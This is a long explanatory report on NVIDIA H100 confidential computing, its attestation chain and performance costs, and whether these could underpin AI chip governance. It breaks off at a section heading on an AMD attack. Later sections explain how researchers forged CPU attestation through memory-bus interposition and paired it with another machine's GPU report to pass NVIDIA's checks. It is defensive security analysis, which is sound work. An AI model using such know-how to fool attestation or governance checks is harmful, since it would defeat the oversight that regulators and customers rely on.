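# NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing and GPU Attestation as a Basis for AI Governance

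## What confidential computing on the H100 protects, and who uses it

The NVIDIA H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Companies buy it mainly to train and run AI models in data centers. In 2023 NVIDIA gave it a confidential computing mode. With the mode on, a customer who rents an H100 in someone else's server can keep code and data hidden from whoever runs that server. The chip can also send an outsider signed evidence of its identity and of its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. NVIDIA built and sells these features for privacy and security, but policy analysts think governments or treaty partners might also build on them to check where AI chips are and how their owners use them. Whether that is realistic depends first on what the mode protects, whom it protects against, and who decides to switch it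 on.

### Some background

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption has long covered the first two states, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that data in use stayed at risk until recently. Processors normally compute on unencrypted data, so anyone with full control of the machine could read it. In a cloud data center, the operator has that control through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and assigns memory and devices to each.

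Confidential computing takes that power away from the operator. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the operator cannot read or alter. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside the TEE of a server's main processor (CPU), using AMD's SEV-SNP technology or Intel's TDX. The H100 can provide confidential computing only alongside a CPU with one of these technologies. The GPU joins the protected area that the CPU has already set up.

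Customers also need a reason to believe that the protection exists. Attestation, the H100's signed report to the customer, provides one. It relies on a root of trust, the foundation for every later security check, which in the H100 consists of circuitry on the chip and a private key that NVIDIA burns into each chip's fuses. Attestation also uses hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

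### From film protection to the H100

The H100's confidential computing design goes back to copy protection for films. When an NVIDIA GPU plays a protected film, it has to keep the decoded frames in memory where a pirate cannot copy them. NVIDIA therefore built in a "video protected region". Any part of the chip that reads from this region triggers a fault if it then tries to write outside it, except for a secured display engine that sends the frames to the screen. When confidential computing arrived on CPUs, a few NVIDIA engineers began to ask whether a similar restriction could protect computation.

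The Ampere generation of GPUs, which preceded the H100, had the hardware for a partial version of confidential computing. New firmware set up an enclave in GPU memory. Only one secure microcontroller could both read from the enclave and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote. This kept data secret but not code, and it could not guarantee that an attacker had not altered either. NVIDIA named the result Ampere Protected Memory to distinguish it from full confidential computing, and Microsoft offered it in a preview on its Azure cloud service.

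Late in the H100's development, the engineers asked for the hardware needed for a full version of confidential computing, and the chip's design teams managed to fit it in. Early access began in July 2023. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) advised developers to use the early releases only with representative code and data, which ruled out real secrets. The release notes for general availability are dated February 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024). NVIDIA announced the release that April, with support for one GPU per virtual machine.

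### How the mode works

The H100 has three confidential computing modes. In CC-Off, it behaves as an ordinary GPU. In CC-On, all the protections are active, and the chip's performance counters are off because an observer could use them to infer what a workload is doing. CC-DevTools turns the counters back on so that programmers can diagnose slow programs. NVIDIA describes this as a partial mode with security protections disabled, and the attestation report shows when a GPU is using it.

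The machine's operator chooses between them by sending a command over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, or through the server's separate management controller. The setting survives resets until the operator changes it. It is up to the customer to check the setting and withhold the data if confidential computing is off. Nothing in this arrangement requires an operator to use confidential computing, and any plan to build rules on it has to deal with that.

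A confidential session then goes as follows:

1. The operator sets the mode and resets the GPU. Firmware on the chip wipes its memory and internal state, raises a hardware firewall, and only afterwards opens the PCIe connection.
2. GPU memory now has an unprotected part and a "compute protected region", which will hold the customer's code and data. One firewall blocks the CPU from this region and from most of the chip's control registers. Another blocks neighboring GPUs, which could otherwise reach in over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.
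3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret key with the GPU. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties arrive at a shared key even if others are listening.
4. The customer's software checks the attestation report. If the report passes, the GPU may run programs.
5. When the customer has finished, the operator resets the GPU. The keys disappear and the firmware wipes the memory again before the next customer arrives.

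The CPU blocks every device, including the GPU, from accessing the memory of a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA therefore routes data between the two chips through a "bounce buffer" in ordinary shared memory that both can access. The driver encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU's copy engine then fetches the data, checks it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the same route in reverse. Someone who controls the host can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.

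The encryption method, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, also attaches to each message a tag that reveals any alteration. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message that an attacker records and resends fails the check. The CPU's commands to the GPU are protected in the same way. Inside the protected region, the GPU computes on unencrypted data. Only the copy engines can move data out of the region, and their hardware encrypts it as it leaves.

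### What stays unencrypted, and what Blackwell changed

The H100 does not encrypt its main memory. That memory sits in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA considers it secure against everyday physical attack tools, though Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. The RTX PRO 6000, a card from the newer Blackwell generation, uses memory outside the GPU package, where it is easier to reach. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) state that this card encrypts the traffic to and from that memory.

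Links between GPUs are the other gap, and their exposure depends on the configuration. In the H100's original confidential mode, each virtual machine gets one GPU and the firewall blocks the rest, so there is no traffic between GPUs to protect. But many large models do not fit on one GPU. In April 2025 NVIDIA released a second mode, Protected PCIe, which assigns eight H100s or H200s (a later chip of the same Hopper generation) and the four switches between them to a single confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic to and from the CPU but leaves traffic between the GPUs, which travels over NVLink, unencrypted. NVIDIA gave speed as the reason. Assigning the whole group to one customer keeps other customers out, but it would not stop someone who tapped the links inside the server.

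Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink at close to full speed, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The software took longer, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still supported only one B200, a Blackwell data-center chip, per confidential virtual machine. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed the B200 and the newer B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with encrypted links.

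| Configuration | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU links | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffer | Blocked | Plain, inside package |
| H100 or H200, eight GPUs | Encrypted, through bounce buffer | Plain | Plain, inside package |
| B200 or B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted, through bounce buffer | Encrypted | Plain, inside package |
| RTX PRO 6000, one GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffer | None in use | Encrypted, outside package |

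Blackwell can in principle avoid the bounce buffer by using TDISP, a newer protocol that lets a device enter the TEE directly and encrypts the PCIe link in hardware, if the CPU supports it too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the test system. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA.

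### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing barely slows the calculation itself. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication, the core operation of AI models, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed on a B300. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands across an encrypted link.

In August 2023, NVIDIA said that encrypted data moved between the CPU and GPU at roughly 4 gigabytes per second, limited by the CPU's encryption speed. At that rate, filling an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 20 seconds. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large transfers in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 with confidential computing off.

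This matters less when the GPU does more computing per byte transferred. At 4 gigabytes per second, a job that moves 4 gigabytes spends one second on the transfer. That is half of the total time if the GPU then computes for one second, but only 1 percent if it computes for 99 seconds. Language models transfer little data relative to the computing they do, because the server loads the model's weights once and afterwards only a few kilobytes cross the link for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces.

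Commands are a separate expense, and for language models often the larger one. Sending a single command to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's tests with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12 microseconds however small the task. The added time per step is then roughly

extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In a check on a 9-billion-parameter model that needed about 185 commands per step, the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, close to what the formula gives. If the server handles more users at once, each step does more work but the extra time stays the same, so the percentage slowdown falls. Software can also record a sequence of commands once and replay it as a single command, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a stripped-down test.

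Few published measurements show how confidential computing affects performance on Hopper, the H100's generation of GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026) report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that measurements published before 2026 covered single GPUs, except for one paper on several GPUs that relied on emulated drivers. In their own tests on eight H200s, confidential computing slowed training by 18 percent when it updated a whole model and by 32 percent when it updated only a small add-on. The lighter method does less computing per step, so the overhead is a larger share of the total time. They also found that confidential computing slows each command by a larger factor on Blackwell than on Hopper, but could not establish why.

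For Blackwell there are now four sets of results:

| Source | Workload | Loss with the mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Running models, well-configured software | About 1–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight GPUs, standard 16-bit precision | 10–13% more time or less throughput |
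| NVIDIA | Running a large model, patched software | 1–7.5% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang | Running language models | 13–27% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Running models | About 1% to over 100% longer wait per token |
| Verma and Drean | Training on eight GPUs | 21–30% of throughput |

Most of the variation in the figures for running models comes from software. With confidential computing on, copying each finished token back to the CPU can hold up the program that schedules the next step. Patched software hands the copying to a separate worker, which nearly eliminates the delay. Even then, the loss depends on the workload. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14 percent loss for answers of 256 tokens and about 1 percent for answers of 2,048. All four groups work for companies that sell either the chips or services built on them, so their unfavorable results are perhaps more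 persuasive than their favorable ones. A loss of a few percent looks achievable, but only if the operator tunes the system.

The effect on training speed is less certain. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which software cannot remove. Neither they nor Verma and Drean trained on more than one server, whereas the largest models train across thousands of GPUs in many servers. Confidential computing mode also prevents network cards from writing directly to GPU memory, as they normally do, so traffic between servers has to go through the CPU. Nobody in this group has measured how much that would slow training.

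### Who uses it

Microsoft was the first cloud provider to offer confidential computing on the H100, according to Su in *Now in General Availability*. Its service left preview on September 24, 2024. In *General Availability*, Hande (2024) recommended it for small and medium-sized models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. That advice fits the hardware, since Microsoft lists a single size with one H100 and 94 gigabytes of GPU memory. Microsoft's documentation pairs the GPU with AMD's SEV-SNP. Google has moved to Blackwell, and its confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000 were in preview in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026).

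Buyers mostly want one of three things. The first is private inference, where a user sends a question to a model without the operator seeing it. The most prominent case is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. NVIDIA reports that the service now also runs on Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud, with confidential computing enabled. Smaller firms sell private inference directly. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, runs all its models this way.

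Model developers worry instead about the theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many business customers want to run a proprietary model on machines they control, but a developer that hands over unencrypted weights can't stop the customer from copying them. In NVIDIA's published reference design for this situation, the model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. Here the customer is also the operator, and the mode protects the developer against the customer. IT-Online reported that Google uses the technology to offer its Gemini models on customers' premises, where it protects the customer's prompts as well as the model. Dell and SpaceXAI have a similar arrangement.

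The third group handles data under legal restrictions. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* names healthcare, finance and government-backed "sovereign" AI as markets. The speech software company Deepgram works with the security firm Fortanix to run voice models for regulated industries. NVIDIA cautions these buyers that the technology does not by itself certify that a workload meets the rules. NVIDIA's customer list does not show how many chips run with the mode on, so the share of AI computing that runs under these protections is unknown.

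## How an H100 proves its identity and firmware

A customer who sends secrets to a rented H100 needs to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. NVIDIA relies on three easily confused mechanisms to establish this: secure boot, measured boot and attestation.

Secure boot is a start-up process that rejects firmware without the maker's signature. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware also blocks changes to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Measured boot records hashes of the firmware and settings that the chip actually loaded, without blocking any of them. It stores the hashes in registers that later firmware can add to but not overwrite. Attestation sends these measurements to an outside party as part of a report signed by the device. The software or service that checks the report is called the verifier.

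If an operator installs an old firmware version with a known flaw, secure boot will accept it unless NVIDIA has revoked that version, because the signature is genuine. Measured boot will record the firmware's hash, but only attestation lets a remote customer detect the old version and withhold their data.

NVIDIA built up these protections over several generations. Its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta-generation V100. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defenses against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip so that it skips a check. NVIDIA reports that the on-chip root of trust and measured boot with attestation arrived only with Hopper. Ampere Protected Memory had an early form of attestation, but an answer in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* describes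 it as a proof of concept. Any rule that depends on attestation therefore leaves out the large stock of older chips.

### The boot chain

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of how the H100 starts up. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it from NVIDIA's open-source driver, its patents and their own experiments. For the order of the steps they rely on an NVIDIA engineer's answer in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*, which describes the sequence as approximate:

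1. The external root of trust is a separate security chip that some boards carry. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, and it checks the firmware of the next processor before loading it.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), on the H100 itself, starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the FSP's firmware a second time, or for the first time if the board has no external chip. The FSP then checks the first piece of firmware for the GSP.
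3. The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs that first piece, which in turn checks and loads the GSP's main firmware. The GSP manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with NVIDIA's driver.
4. SEC2, another security processor, starts last. It appears to set up the protected memory region, and it verifies or decrypts commands and data that arrive from the CPU.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in ordinary memory that the operator can access. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver then sends the FSP a message with the location of the firmware's first piece, its hash, a public key and a signature. An operator could alter the firmware in memory, but the signature check would then fail and the FSP would not start it.

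Public accounts disagree about which processor produces the attestation report. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA talk and SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents, while according to the forum answer, part of the GSP signs the report. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because all of these processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is probably right for a customer who already trusts NVIDIA. The difference would matter more to a government that wanted to audit the mechanism, because public documents don't establish which code can access the signing key.

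### Keys, certificates and measurements

The private key in each H100's fuses is unique to that chip. Nertney reports that NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every copy of the private one outside the chip. This device identity key does not sign attestation reports directly. At each full reset the chip derives a second key from its fused secret and the measurements of certain firmware:

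attestation key = function of (fused secret, firmware measurements).

The same chip with the same firmware always arrives at the same attestation key. If the measured firmware changes, so does the key.

An outsider also needs evidence that the key belongs to an NVIDIA chip. This comes from certificates, signed statements that tie a public key to its holder. The H100's chain has five:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
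|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | GPU |
| Device identity | This individual GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates | Driver |
| Model | The next NVIDIA authority up | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's own top-level key | Verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because a compromised driver could supply a forged root and a forged chain to match.

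The report has 64 measurement slots, each with a hash of a component or setting. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA measures only selected registers that matter for security, because the whole chip holds far too much changing data. It also checks that the GPU has completed its confidential computing setup.

A verifier checks a hash by comparing it with an expected value. For each release, NVIDIA therefore publishes a signed list of expected measurements, called a reference integrity manifest (RIM). The driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU's board) have separate manifests because NVIDIA updates them separately. Anyone can look up the available manifests on a public NVIDIA server, as shown on a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body.

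Despite its name, the "driver manifest" covers the GPU firmware that ships with NVIDIA's driver, according to a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* GPU attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. A user in the thread reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver. Since the driver holds the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, a customer has to verify it through the CPU's own attestation.

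### A worked example

Suppose a company stores the encrypted weights of its model on a rented server with one H100. It keeps the decryption key in a key service that it runs elsewhere. The GPU has driver version 550.90.07 and VBIOS version 96.00.9F.00.01, the sample versions in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the fields that a verifier returns. With the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), NVIDIA's cloud verifier, the check runs roughly as Nertney describes:

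1. The company's confidential virtual machine generates a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits, and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it with the attestation key.
3. The virtual machine sends the report, the certificates and the nonce to NRAS. NRAS rejects the request if it has recently processed the same nonce from the same device.
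4. NRAS follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root. It also asks NVIDIA's status service, which uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature on the report.
5. NRAS fetches the manifests for the two versions, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. NRAS returns a signed token with the results and an expiry time.
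7. The key service checks the token and the CPU's attestation report against the company's own rules. If both pass, it releases the decryption key to the virtual machine.

The nonce prevents an operator from recording a good report, installing weaker firmware and presenting the old report again, because the GPU has to sign a value that did not exist before the request.

The last step depends on software outside the GPU. In one setup that NVIDIA documents, a program called Trustee checks the evidence against the customer's policy and releases a secret only if the evidence passes. The H100 cannot enforce this check. If a customer skips it and sends the key anyway, the model will still work and the customer will get no warning.

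### How failures appear

Outdated firmware can produce several different results, and one of them is a pass:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Firmware without NVIDIA's signature | Secure boot refuses it |
| Old firmware with a valid manifest | Pass, with the old version number in the results |
| Manifest certificate on hold | Warning |
| Manifest certificate revoked | Failure: "RIM Bundle is revoked" |
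| No manifest for the driver | Failure: "Unsupported Driver Version" |
| Measurements differ from the manifest | Failure: mismatch |
| GPU's own certificate revoked | Failure: "Evidence is not valid" |

A customer who wants only recent firmware therefore has to set a minimum version and compare it with the version in the results. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the manifest status of each firmware release. It also states that servers with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to downgrade to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

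Revocation of a GPU's certificate is more serious. The messages in the table come from NRAS as Nertney described it in 2023. NVIDIA's Python tools instead report that the certificate chain failed its revocation check, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. But revocation only changes the status that NVIDIA's service reports and sends no command to the chip. An owner who never requests attestation could keep using a revoked H100 for ordinary work, so revocation is a weak sanction against anyone who does not need outsiders' trust.

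A genuine, untampered GPU can also fail attestation. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change, and NVIDIA warns that the repaired GPUs can fail attestation as a result. The sample driver in the worked example is old enough to have this problem. Anyone who treated a failed report as proof of tampering would first need a way to rule out such cases.

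### Local verification and NVIDIA's servers

A customer can also run the checks inside the virtual machine, with a local verifier whose source code NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA presents NRAS as the main option and calls it the most secure. NRAS runs in its own protected enclave, and a third party can rely on its signed token. A local result is useful mainly to people who already trust the virtual machine that produced it.

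Local verification still depends partly on NVIDIA, which supplies the manifests and revocation status that the verifier needs. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, also depends on NVIDIA. By default, it checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), so the customer gets no token if NRAS is unavailable. Intel also offers a local alternative that avoids the call to NRAS but still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA (Intel, 2026).

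Sites without an internet connection can keep copies of this data. NVIDIA offers software for this called Trust Outpost, but access requires an agreement with the company, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The copies can also go out of date, so if NVIDIA revokes a certificate on Monday, a site that last updated its copies on Sunday will still accept it.

In principle, a government could write its own verifier and check every signature without NVIDIA's help. It would still have to rely on NVIDIA to say which measurements are good, because most of the firmware is closed and outsiders cannot easily judge what a given hash represents. This dependence seems a bigger obstacle to a treaty between rivals than the location of the server that compares the measurements.

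The arrangement also gives NVIDIA information about its customers. Under terms last modified in September (NVIDIA, 2026), the company collects attestation data, service metadata and telemetry from its attestation software. It may also collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs. The terms also list the device's "unique identity key pair", but if NVIDIA destroys its copies of the private key, it can hold only the public key. NVIDIA promises to delete the data once it no longer needs them to provide the service or for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and these purposes do not include export enforcement.

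Commercial use requires a paid license, while development use is free. Licensed customers must keep usage records for at least three years after the subscription ends, and NVIDIA may audit them. NVIDIA could therefore learn something about where and how much customers use confidential computing, but only if they use its services and follow its terms.

### What a pass proves

A successful check gives an outsider 31 fields of information about each GPU, according to the current version of NVIDIA's list. They cover the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, the status of secure boot and debugging, and the outcome of the various checks. None of them records the chip's location, its owner or the program it is running.

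A genuine H100 smuggled into a country where export rules forbid it will still pass attestation if its firmware is in order and NVIDIA has not revoked its certificate. The report proves that a particular NVIDIA chip signed a fresh nonce while running known firmware, but not where the chip is. The IP address that reaches NVIDIA is at best a clue to the chip's location, because the owner can route the request through another country. A request that goes through Intel's service would presumably show Intel's address. A report from China is not suspicious in itself, since NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list the firmware needed for confidential computing on the H800 and H20, Hopper chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.

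Attestation is slightly more useful when a chip is resold. The identity key stays in the chip's fuses, so the buyer cannot give the chip a new identity. If the seller had registered the device identifier, a later attestation report could show that the same chip still works and that whoever submitted the report had access to it, but not who they were or whether they owned it. A registry of owners would have to come from sales records or inspections, and attestation could then help match a physical chip to an entry.

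A prohibited training run is the hardest of these cases. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings but not the customer's programs, so an H100 training a banned model can return the same measurements as one transcribing speech. Confidential computing adds to the problem by stopping the data center's operator from looking inside the virtual machine. The CPU's attestation can cover the software image the virtual machine started from, but this helps only if the verifier knows that image and can tell what it will do with the data it later receives.

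### With confidential computing off

All of this assumes that the operator has switched the mode on. Because the operator controls the setting, it matters a great deal for governance whether an H100 can be attested with the mode off. NVIDIA does not answer this directly in its public documents, but the available evidence suggests that it cannot, at least with the GPU's standard attestation report.

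The driver obtains the report over SPDM, an industry protocol that devices use to authenticate themselves and exchange keys. Gu and colleagues describe the driver opening an SPDM session when confidential computing is enabled. Nertney states that none of the encryption and authentication paths are active when the mode is off. Intel's attestation software for the C programming language lists an enabled confidential computing mode as a requirement. In the forum thread *Does H800 support HCC?*, a user asks whether a successful attestation means that confidential computing is running and is told, "For the most part, yes." Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode, is separate and has its own attestation tools.

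Boards with an external root-of-trust chip are a partial exception. According to the forum answer on the boot chain, that chip can attest to itself and to the contents of the flash memory through the server's management connection. This route does not go through the GPU's driver, so it may well work in any mode. It would give an outsider evidence about the stored firmware, which is less than the GPU's own report on the firmware and settings it has loaded.

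The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads, so an H100 with confidential computing off should still refuse unsigned firmware. However, its owner has no standard GPU report to show anyone. A regulator who asked for one and received nothing could not tell whether the owner was hiding something or had just left confidential computing off.

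## Where the protection fails

Even with confidential computing on, an attestation report is only as trustworthy as the hardware that holds the signing keys. Since October 2025, researchers have shown several ways to forge reports from the Intel and AMD CPUs that the H100 depends on. One method used equipment costing less than $1,000, and another needed only software. How much this matters depends on who the attacker is, and the chipmakers had cloud customers in mind when they decided which attackers to defend against.

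### Which attackers the vendors plan for

The H100's threat model, which describes the attackers its design should withstand, extends the host CPU's. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who can control everything on the server outside the confidential virtual machine, including the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. This attacker can also read and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove it from the server.

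The threat model excludes loss of availability, since whoever runs a server can always switch it off. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to reach its memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), data in that memory is unencrypted because encryption would slow every memory access. Gu and colleagues consider such physical attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

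Intel and AMD do not promise protection against much simpler physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the ordinary motherboard slots that hold a server's main memory. Because the H100 relies on the CPU, this weaker promise limits the protection of the whole system.

These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator and whom the provider's physical security helps protect. In a governance scheme, the chip's owner may be the adversary. The owner keeps the server in their own building, has years to work on it, and can buy spare machines to practice on. An owner with thousands of GPUs can also afford to destroy a few. A GPU that stops responding is also a bigger problem for a regulator, who cannot choose a different owner to inspect, than for a customer, who can change providers.

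### What outsiders could check on the H100

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, presented their study of the H100's confidential mode at the MLSys conference in 2026. They used a server with AMD CPUs and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log communication between the CPU and GPU, and inspected the shared memory from the host's side, as a malicious operator would.

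They began with the GPU's control registers, small storage locations for settings and status that the host can normally reach over PCIe. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential computing off and then on:

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 12% | 99.78% |
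| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall therefore hides almost everything. NVIDIA keeps a few registers open for managing the GPU but does not document them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 1,042 readable fields are harmless. The scan also tested only reading, so it does not show what a host can still change.

The team next traced six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They decoded 1,588 types of driver command and logged 4,394 memory transfers.

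| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Contents encrypted, but headers and queue positions exposed |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted, but timing hints at the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted, but a pointer reveals when a fault occurs |
| Shared CPU–GPU address space | Mostly protected, but one set-up channel has exposed queue data |
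| Wiping of freed memory | Commands signed but readable, completion signals unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Unknown, because key software is closed |

The exposed queue positions are probably the most serious of these findings. A host that alters them could reorder, repeat or drop commands, but could not read or rewrite their contents. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity. They did not steal a model or a customer's data, and they rate the leak from memory faults as low risk.

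The unknown entry, the CUDA route, is more troubling than the confirmed leaks because it carries the customer's programs, data and model weights, and the researchers could only reason about how NVIDIA ought to protect it. They complain that closed firmware, missing specifications and the system's complexity prevent outsiders from verifying its security. A rival government would have much less reason than a cloud customer to accept NVIDIA's word on this.

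### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could attack the memory of current server CPUs. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts. The attack requires physical access and control of the host's operating system. An outside hacker would struggle to get both, but a server's owner already has them.

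These CPUs are vulnerable because they encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers used these patterns to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had Intel's "UpToDate" status. They could then sign reports claiming that software was running inside a TDX virtual machine when it had no protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected platforms as the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server CPUs and the newer Xeon 6.

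The AMD result was narrower. On Zen 5 EPYC CPUs, the team extracted a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to these chips that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the traffic from a device on the memory slot. Extracting the program's keys breaks the customer's secrecy, but the team did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points to a likely reason for the difference: Intel's design holds its attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it.

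### Why the GPU's protection fell too

Chuang and colleagues ran two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They did this by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, together with a forged Intel report. They did not break the H100's root of trust or extract an NVIDIA key.

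The swap could work because nothing tied the GPU's report to the virtual machine that presented it. The verifier's nonce shows only that the report is new, and a genuine GPU in another building can sign a new nonce too.

The CPU's attestation normally closes this gap by verifying the software in the virtual machine, since trustworthy software would present only a report from the GPU it is using. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, call confidential virtual machines the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the verifier has two valid signatures but no evidence that the two chips are in the same server.

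The TEE.fail attack would defeat a check on what the chip is computing, because the evidence about the customer's software comes from the CPU. A check that a registered chip still exists would continue to work, because a GPU report still shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip with known firmware answered the request.

Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to a particular CPU, as Sakurai notes, so every forged report identifies the CPU whose key was extracted. A verifier could accept reports only from listed CPUs and check whether any of them appears to be in several places at once. But the owner of a listed CPU could extract its key and use it sparingly to avoid detection.

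### Two answers to "out of scope"

Intel replied that the research did not change its earlier position that this type of physical attack is out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason and says the company plans no mitigation.

The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this defense in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these technologies are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues are more willing to accept the vendors' boundary, but point out that many users ignore it. Some blockchain services let anyone join from anywhere if their machine passes attestation, so the operators these services distrust have physical access to the hardware.

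For cloud privacy, the vendors have a fair case if the customer chooses the provider carefully. An attacker would have to get into a guarded data center, attach the device and control the host, and a large provider has strong commercial reasons to prevent that. The customer is still protected from remote intruders and from administrators who cannot touch the machines, but has to trust the provider's physical security. That is more trust than confidential computing marketing tends to suggest. The guarantee is much weaker with a small or anonymous provider.

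The same reply means that the product was never meant for governance. The owner can take as long as they like, and $1,000 is little compared with the price of an H100 server. A regulator cannot treat the owner's CPU attestation as proof of how the chips are being used unless someone other than the owner controls access to the machines.

### A software attack on AMD's Milan

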